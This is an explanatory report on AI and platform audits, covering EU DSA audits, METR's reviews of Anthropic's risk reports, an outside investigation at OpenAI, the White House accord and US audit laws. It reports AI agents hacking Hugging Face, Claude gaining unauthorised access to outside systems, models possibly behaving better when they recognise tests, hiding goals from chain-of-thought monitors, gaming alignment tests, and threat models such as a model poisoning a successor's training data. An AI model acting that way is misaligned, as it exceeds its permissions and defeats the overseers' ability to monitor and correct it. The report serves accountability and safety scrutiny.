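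The Commission's regulation gives auditors more support for relying on a company's own benchmarks than Holznagel allows. He argues that auditors must measure companies against the law itself, and that the regulation lets them use a company's metrics but not its legal interpretation. But under the regulation, audit criteria should be based on the company's benchmarks, and if a company meets a benchmark the auditor has remarks about, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A company with a lax benchmark can therefore pass with only mild criticism. Auditors could have used these comments far more boldly, but the Commission made the company's benchmark the starting point.

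The published benchmarks are still useful. Before the audits, outsiders did not know what Meta meant by "frequently". Now a regulator, a court or a campaign group can challenge the figure of seven.

### Light tests of the service

The DSA also requires platforms to send an automatic receipt to anyone who reports illegal content. In the published description of its check on Facebook, EY mentions inspecting one submission and confirming that a receipt arrived. This provides almost no evidence of reliability, since by the earlier formula one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. EY was probably relying on the computer-auditing convention that an automated process that works once will work every time. That assumption is reasonable for fixed software but risky for a service that has many versions and changes weekly. Holznagel points to a more ambitious test under an older German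 law on online hate speech, in which evaluators sent platforms a large number of reports and watched what happened.

Auditors were equally cautious about systemic risk. EY inspected the scores YouTube gave each risk and the reasons for them, but its report doesn't show whether EY thought YouTube had identified the right risks. The audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none included a judgement on whether a particular feature should have had one.

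The audit reports by EY, KPMG and Deloitte also contain a general disclaimer about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY gives no opinion or assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring". Holznagel calls this a white flag, since recommender systems are among the main sources of the risks that the law is meant to reduce. The disclaimer may be partly a legal precaution, because EY did inspect some of YouTube's code and documentation. But it means that a positive conclusion is not a finding that the algorithm is safe.

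Some of this caution is understandable, because the Commission completed the audit rules only after the first audit period had begun, and nobody had agreed what a good systemic risk assessment looked like. KPMG says that Articles 34 and 35 are still open to subjective interpretation and that auditors need more guidance. But inexperience becomes a weaker excuse with each round, and the auditors' methods were still hard to follow in the second. KPMG found that auditors did not consistently disclose how they had tested each duty.

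### Three rules in four audit reports

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, January 2026) compared how auditors dealt with algorithms in the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It focused on three rules that an auditor can hardly check from documents alone, and recorded the method, evidence and definitions each auditor described.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
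|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the option worked throughout the year |
| No advertising based on profiles of minors | Said that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to those who say they are under 18 | Age checks not examined, because of the Commission's investigation |
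| No ads targeted by sensitive data, such as health or religion | Confirmed that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

Only the YouTube auditors reported checking whether the settings changed the recommendations, and they did not report by how much. This matters because a setting that is easy to find may still have almost no effect. Meta's reliance on stated age is a bigger weakness, because a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult and can still receive targeted ads. All three checks on sensitive data could miss indirect targeting. For example, an advertiser who cannot select "diabetic" may reach much the same people by selecting interests in glucose monitors and sugar-free recipes.

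Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok's auditors, who admitted what they could not establish, tended to reach less favourable conclusions, while unsupported claims about other platforms passed. If that pattern is general, audits penalise candour, but the sample is small. Two audit firms wrote all four reports, and the reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

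Solarova and colleagues propose simulated users as a remedy, such as matched teenage and adult accounts to check the rule on advertising to minors. The regulation already permits such tests. The researchers specialise in these methods, so they are not neutral, but their argument is sound. Simulated users would also keep auditors from relying on what a platform says about itself. The researchers cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

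### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did not follow the industry group's guidance. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk, but FTI still assessed X's compliance with its systemic-risk duties. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) dates the audit to 27 August 2024. According to Albert, it was the only one of the first 19 audits to reach negative conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation.

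FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said that a separate assessment of the data risks existed, but could not produce it. FTI also criticised X for listing its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" only as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves up more borderline posts but shows them to fewer people, and FTI expected X to consider whether leaving them up created risks. FTI could not verify that X had kept the documents behind its risk assessment, so it reached no conclusion on whether X had met its duty to do so.

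X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. This argument was weak, because a company can write a missing risk assessment without waiting for a ruling, and FTI had complained that X could not show it had one for the data risks.

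X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. According to X (2025), BDO's audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. KPMG found only positive conclusions on the other duties, some with comments.

Changing auditors is legal, and other European audit rules require it after some years. Nobody outside X can prove that it changed auditors to get a more lenient opinion. Albert finds the choice of BDO conspicuous because X could expect BDO to stay silent on the points where FTI had been most critical. Whatever the motive, X went from negative findings on systemic risk to no findings at all, which counts as an improvement in KPMG's percentages for separate duties.

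As a safeguard, the audit rules require each auditor to check whether the company met its Article 37 duties in the previous audit, including the duty to take due account of the recommendations. BDO therefore had to consider how X had treated FTI's recommendations. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) nevertheless contained no negative conclusion on any duty, by KPMG's count.

BDO's overall opinion on X was still negative. KPMG attributes this to the number of open investigations. EY had given Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. The regulation allows a negative overall opinion only when at least one conclusion is negative, so BDO's result is hard to reconcile with the rules. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think that X had done as badly in BDO's audit as in FTI's.

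### Have the audits led to enforcement?

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. According to the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*, the fine covered the blue checkmarks that X sells, its archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data. X said it would challenge the decision in court. The fine did not cover systemic risk, which was the subject of FTI's most critical findings and was still under investigation by the Commission.

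The audit is unlikely to have prompted the fine, because the Commission opened its case eight months before FTI finished and sent X provisional findings on all three subjects in July 2024, a month before FTI finished. X apparently cited an audit in its own defence, since the contents page of the decision by the European Commission (2026) lists a "claim regarding the conclusions of the independent audit" among X's arguments about its advertising archive. The Commission found a breach anyway, so a company cannot count on an auditor's view to protect it.

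Other cases also seem to have begun with something other than an audit. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information from the Commission by January 2026, of which 15 led to investigations. In November 2025 the Irish media regulator opened an investigation into how X handles complaints, which Coimisiún na Meán (2025) attributes to its own supervisors' concerns, information from the campaign group HateAid and a user's complaint. BDO had finished its audit ten weeks earlier and reached no negative conclusion on complaint handling or any other duty. The Commission issued findings against the marketplace Temu in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*), although Temu had published no audit by December 2025.

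The Commission's regulation describes audits as one of several sources of information for regulators, and the Commission never promised that they would lead to enforcement. Officials may have used them in ways that were not made public. Audits may also improve companies' conduct without fines. Auditors no longer reach negative conclusions on recommender systems, possibly because companies fixed what auditors had criticised. But auditors tested those systems lightly, so some of the change may be due to better documentation.

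The Commission has been less helpful on the gaps. When Albert wrote, after the December 2025 fine, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may skip duties under investigation. It could easily settle this by telling auditors to judge the evidence they have and to state that the Commission may know more.

### ChatGPT's first audit

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

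That figure counts people who use ChatGPT for search, so it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit must cover. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. An answer based on a web search fits this definition well, but it is less clear whether an answer from the model's training alone does, or a long conversation about someone's loneliness. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* names ChatGPT without separating its functions. It also lists users' "physical and mental well-being" among the risks that the newly designated services must assess, which would make little sense if only the web links mattered. OpenAI could still argue for a narrow scope, and the first auditor would then have to accept or reject that argument in writing.

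Labelling ChatGPT a search engine also affects how the DSA protects teenagers who use it. The DSA's specific duty to keep minors safe applies to online platforms, as do its rules on complaints and on profiling minors for advertising. On the wording of the law, a search engine is not an online platform. Teenagers' protection would therefore depend mainly on Articles 34 and 35, the provisions on systemic risk that auditors have been most reluctant to judge on substance.

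Suppose OpenAI states in its risk assessment that ChatGPT "responds supportively" to users at risk of self-harm. An auditor who followed the first-round pattern would confirm that OpenAI had identified the risk, written a policy and named someone to monitor it. A better auditor would turn the phrase into a measurable criterion, as in the earlier self-harm example. The regulation supports this approach. It mentions chat functions based on language models, directs auditors to examine the company's controls first, and recommends combining methods, especially where those controls are weak. It also calls for samples that reflect personalisation and any important changes to the service during the year. An auditor of ChatGPT would therefore test accounts with memory as well as new ones, and every major model released in that period.

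The auditor must also decide what to do if the Commission opens an investigation during the year. Under the industry group's guidance, an investigation into self-harm could lead the auditor to say nothing about self-harm.

Rijo says the duties begin at the end of December 2026, while the Commission says that the services have four months, "by January 2027". The first audit period starts when those four months are over, and the auditor has up to a year from then to finish the report. OpenAI can take another three months to publish it. The first audit of ChatGPT may therefore not be public until spring 2028, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models that the auditor tested.

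## Outside reviews agreed with frontier AI developers

A frontier developer can also invite an outsider to examine its work when no law requires it. The two sides negotiate the review's questions, the reviewer's access and the rules for publication, and either can withdraw. METR, a non-profit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, publishes unusually detailed accounts of its terms, so its reviews are useful examples of what such agreements can achieve.

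### How a negotiated review works

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argue that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They describe the report as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

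Anthropic and METR had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked METR's text before publication. According to METR, they had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for leaked secrets and would not approve or reject conclusions about risk. Anthropic made no changes. But a reviewer can rely on an informal understanding only while relations are good, so a promise this important should be written into the contract.

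Anthropic also set the main question by asking METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and on the passages the company planned to remove. METR was therefore judging a case Anthropic had written, a narrower job than searching the company for risks. The report covered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also received the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

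A company can mislead a reviewer by leaving things out. To guard against this, METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of statements that it needed to be true. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no other essential information that METR lacked. Anthropic had to say in writing whether it could confirm each statement and explain why. METR also asked it to let employees read the answers, so that they could spot any lies.

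METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately, but METR interviewed only one before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a very limited check on a large company. METR could not publish the answers.

The checklist still exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it replies. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, so people who monitor its reasoning would miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

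Anthropic also had a chance to reply to METR's criticisms and fix the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 minor and 3 significant. The changes improved the report, but readers saw only METR's verdict on the corrected version. In 2026 METR solved this problem by twice publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised texts and recommending that people read the review of the original.

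### Grading the redactions

METR compared the full sabotage report with the version that Anthropic planned to publish. It considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed and how much, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

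METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said these details could help people misuse AI or help its competitors, and METR accepted both reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public text, which gave readers some assurance that nothing had been removed without notice.

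Only a few of the redactions mattered to METR's assessment. They concerned how much Anthropic had increased the computing power behind Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. This information helped METR rule out a sudden jump in ability. At METR's suggestion, the public report says that Anthropic shared an estimate of the increase, but it does not give the number. METR could not verify the estimate and had to trust Anthropic, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment of a number they could not see.

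METR then graded the reasoning and evidence behind each of Anthropic's claims. It gave none of them the worst grade, "critical", which was for a flaw severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. It agreed that the risk was low for all nine kinds of sabotage. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals "instinctively", without any written reasoning that would reveal them. METR considered this unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

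### Five agreements, for changing reasons

METR published reviews of four more Anthropic arguments over the next year or so. Two of them concerned the parts of the 186-page August 2026 risk report on misalignment and automated research. The report also covers chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

| Review | Subject | What METR used | Conclusion | Main reservation |
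|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, calls with staff | Agreed that the risk was low | The models might have bad goals that did not show in their written reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | The model may have behaved better because it recognised the tests |
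| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Public report and some non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's July models | Internal version of the report only | Best guess was that the risk was low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the July models | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Agreed that the risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

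The details of METR's reviews are much less favourable to Anthropic than the five agreements in a row, which might suggest that METR is too lenient. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. That evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey asked too few people and offered answers that were too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

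The March review relied on similar evidence. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Uneventful public use is evidence of safety, but a reviewer who needs it to be confident cannot give the same assurance before a model's release. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

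By October 2026 METR's agreement was weaker still. Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low also will not hold for long, because each new model is likely to be more capable.

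How much the conclusion should reassure the public depends heavily on how likely the review was to detect a high risk. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If a review would conclude "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, that conclusion should lower the reader's estimate only to about 7%. If the review would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same conclusion should lower the estimate to about 1%.

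METR's assessment of redactions also became less favourable. In 2025 it found that Anthropic withheld little of importance. In October 2026, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for asking a reviewer to comment on redactions, since nobody else outside the company could have noticed the discrepancy.

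The terms of the October review allowed Anthropic to redact any part of it or block its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. METR disclosed this in a statement about redactions at the top of the review. An unused veto can still influence a review, because the reviewer may tone down a draft to avoid provoking it. A company can also use its veto to hide a review completely, so the reviews published under such terms may omit the worst results.

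### Deeper access and a thinner public record

Anthropic has since dropped the veto. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, much as GovAI proposed the same month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

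The right to redact can matter nearly as much as a veto. On 5 November METR published a "high-access" study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

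With more access, METR therefore saw more, but the public could check less of its review. The lightweight October review contained no redactions, partly because METR had seen only one document. In November METR saw far more, but redactions mean that readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the evidence.

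As a partial remedy, METR has negotiated the right to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In the November study, it also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This lets readers see where the gaps are, although METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

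A second reviewer with the same access would help more. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. If one of them examined the evidence behind METR's study and independently reached the same conclusion, readers would not need to rely on METR alone. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

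Secrecy also limits criticism within the reviewing organisation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These restrictions make companies more willing to share information, but they leave fewer colleagues to challenge a weak conclusion.

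Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal problems before the review begins. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, and announced three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. An internal reviewer could have asked for the same material, but apparently none had.

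### One assessment of four companies

A company that commissions a review of its own report chooses the argument the reviewer assesses. METR wanted to start from a broader question, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk from loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. METR asked donors for about $5 million, which it said it could use well for this work in 2026.

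METR published the first result, its Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. The pilot covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and examined the AI agents they were using internally in February and March. METR needed each company's consent to include it. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, says its work included structuring the assessment and negotiating agreements.

When a reviewer asks several companies the same question, each company finds it harder to limit the reviewer to its best model or strongest argument. If three companies hand over their monitoring records and the fourth refuses, the refusal is conspicuous. METR can also learn from one company what to ask another, as long as it doesn't pass on secrets.

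But a conclusion about the whole industry can hide differences between companies. If three companies had strong controls and one had almost none, "low risk on average" would be a dangerous summary, because one failure could cause a catastrophe. The pilot also included only developers that agreed to join, and the four participants do not have to return. A company with bad news has the most reason to skip the next round, so METR should name any company that leaves.

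### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises and published their report on 26 August.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and the investigators call their answers preliminary. The period in scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, though most of the work concerned the last week. Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research lists what the agreement left out:

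- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI was investigating the incident properly;
- whether its planned fixes were good enough.

Related events outside the agreed dates were also out of scope. These exclusions were reasonable for a six-day visit, but they removed the questions that could have hurt OpenAI most. A customer deciding whether to trust the company would want to know why its safeguards failed and whether it had fixed them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a later New York Times report that staff concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before the hack. The investigators had no mandate to look into such concerns.

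OpenAI gave much better access, supplying about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and making staff available for questions. Three people could not carefully read more than 200 long transcripts a day, so they used automated analysis, for which OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits. If the analysis relied on OpenAI's own models, as those limits suggest, the models may have shared some blind spots with the agents under investigation.

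METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but it says several AI companies, including OpenAI, have given it access to their models and free credits for using them. The credits support METR's evaluations, research and engineering. They are worth money, but an evaluator that refused them would have to test fewer models or ask donors to pay the developers.

The publication terms gave OpenAI considerable control. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the agreement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the investigators corrected errors and made changes to its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Correcting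 errors is an ordinary part of a right of reply, but changes of emphasis and tone are harder for readers to judge because they cannot see the earlier draft.

OpenAI wrote its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. The outside reviewers did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI could therefore benefit from their reputation even on claims they had not verified.

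The investigators nevertheless say that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". In some ways it does, because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them raw records and allowed them to publish within about six weeks of the events. Companies usually have strong legal reasons to keep such incidents private. But the exercise is a much weaker precedent for holding a company to account, since OpenAI decided what the investigators could ask about.

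### Is an invited reviewer independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The article is about METR's planned role inside Anthropic and appeared a month before Anthropic announced the details. Most of its objections apply equally to the OpenAI investigation.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The article argues that professional rules would treat comparable relationships as a conflict of interest for an accountant. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but disclosure does not remove a conflict, as Enron's published consulting fees showed.

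Gyges also says that free tokens worth large sums are a form of payment, and that some of METR's donations come indirectly from people with a stake in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the foundation intended the money for METR but admits that this is unproven. The foundation had earlier funded the organisation from which METR emerged. A more direct connection is Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Coefficient Giving and who wrote, with three others, the sabotage report that METR reviewed in 2025.

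None of this shows that METR altered a finding. Its reviews contain criticisms that Anthropic would surely have preferred not to read, including the May remark about inadequate evidence. Such ties matter most in close cases, where an honest reviewer could reasonably say either "low" or "not shown to be low". In the May and October 2026 reviews, METR severely criticised the company's evidence but agreed with its conclusion. Both conclusions may well have been correct, but a reviewer with no connection to the company might still have refused to endorse them.

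Staffing is a more practical problem. Gyges writes that METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people with employee-like access can examine important decisions closely, but they cannot watch the whole company. METR would need many more staff to do the same at every frontier developer, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts as the developers.

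The hardest objection for METR to answer is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges points out that those supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But an organisation whose main work requires access to AI companies depends on them even if it never takes their money. A contract could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access for several years and requiring the company to explain any early termination publicly.

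METR says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or is providing meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless count METR's 2025 review as an audit, at the lowest of their assurance levels. Cotra, who helped investigate OpenAI, thinks the science is too immature for such audits and notes that a model may score well on alignment tests because it learned to game them in training.

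In all five reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. The most important test would be a finding by METR that a model was too dangerous to release, and nobody knows what either side would do then. Anthropic might delay the release, or it might redact the evidence and go ahead. METR could publish its conclusion but could not stop the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House persuaded six companies to promise outside review, but most of the details were missing. The accord's four points cover internal monitoring, safety controls, outside assessment, and a committee of independent board members to review progress. Duball reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump still opposed federal legislation on the subject. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord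 "a start".

In December the six signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to dates, which the White House published on X. According to Stan, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing an audit.

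The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so a contract signed in December may not specify what the auditor should judge. The standards are also internal, so the company will write them itself. The EU's platform audits have shown how much a company can gain from defining its own benchmarks.

The accord leaves the auditor's qualifications and independence undefined. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. The EU's rules would probably bar such a firm from auditing a platform, but the accord contains no such bar. Several other matters are also open:

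- whether the audit covers models that the company uses only internally;
- what records and staff the auditor can see;
- whether the company can redact or veto the report;
- whether anyone outside the company will read it;
- what happens if the auditor finds a serious fault.

A company could therefore keep the pledge by giving an embedded team access to almost everything, or by having a firm spend a week checking whether a safety policy exists. It could also keep the pledge by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it received no report for years.

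Even Anthropic's arrangement with METR may not meet the December commitment, which is to hire an auditor. The September text allowed "auditors or evaluators", and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. But METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and has said that it does not claim to audit them. If the White House accepts METR as the auditor, the other five companies could offer unpaid reviews too, on whatever terms they can negotiate.

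## Laws that require AI audits or license auditors

The White House accord lets companies decide what their auditors examine and what happens after a bad result. A law can specify both, but New York City's audit law for hiring software, in effect since 2023, has changed little. In 2026 three US states passed laws on AI audits, and members of Congress introduced a more ambitious bill.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

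New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool will be used. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

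The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

> Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool shortlists 120 of 300 white applicants, or 40%, and 45 of 150 Black applicants, or 30%. If white applicants have the highest rate of any group, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

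The ratio can also miss bias in the decisions that matter most. If a tool scores applicants, the city's rules base the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and 305 of the men and 195 of the women score above the median. The ratio for women is 0.96, close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 42 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.29. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or how the auditor gets access to the algorithm.

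### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another study that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. A company whose recruiters give equal weight to a score and an interview can conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

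Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed, but an employer with a worse result also has a strong reason to drop the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, rather than publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

The city has done little to find out which employers are covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city handled complaints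 inconsistently and seldom looked for violations on its own. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants who don't know that software screened them cannot complain about it.

Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), so many employers had little to fear. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may have improved since. It would be simpler to require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses hiring software and, if so, why it thinks the law does or does not apply.

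### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is much clearer who must be audited than under New York City's law.

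Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California lawmakers, the Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job.

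*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. The weakness is that those standards may be inadequate. If a company promises two days of tests for whether its model helps with biological weapons, and runs them, the auditor should report compliance even if two days is far too short. A company that promised a month of tests and stopped after three weeks would do worse in the audit despite testing ten times as long. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, much as the EU's platform audits reward lax benchmarks.

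The audits required by the Illinois law also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or enormous property damage from causes such as AI-assisted weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The law therefore does not cover how an assistant responds to suicidal users, and neither do the frontier AI laws in California and New York.

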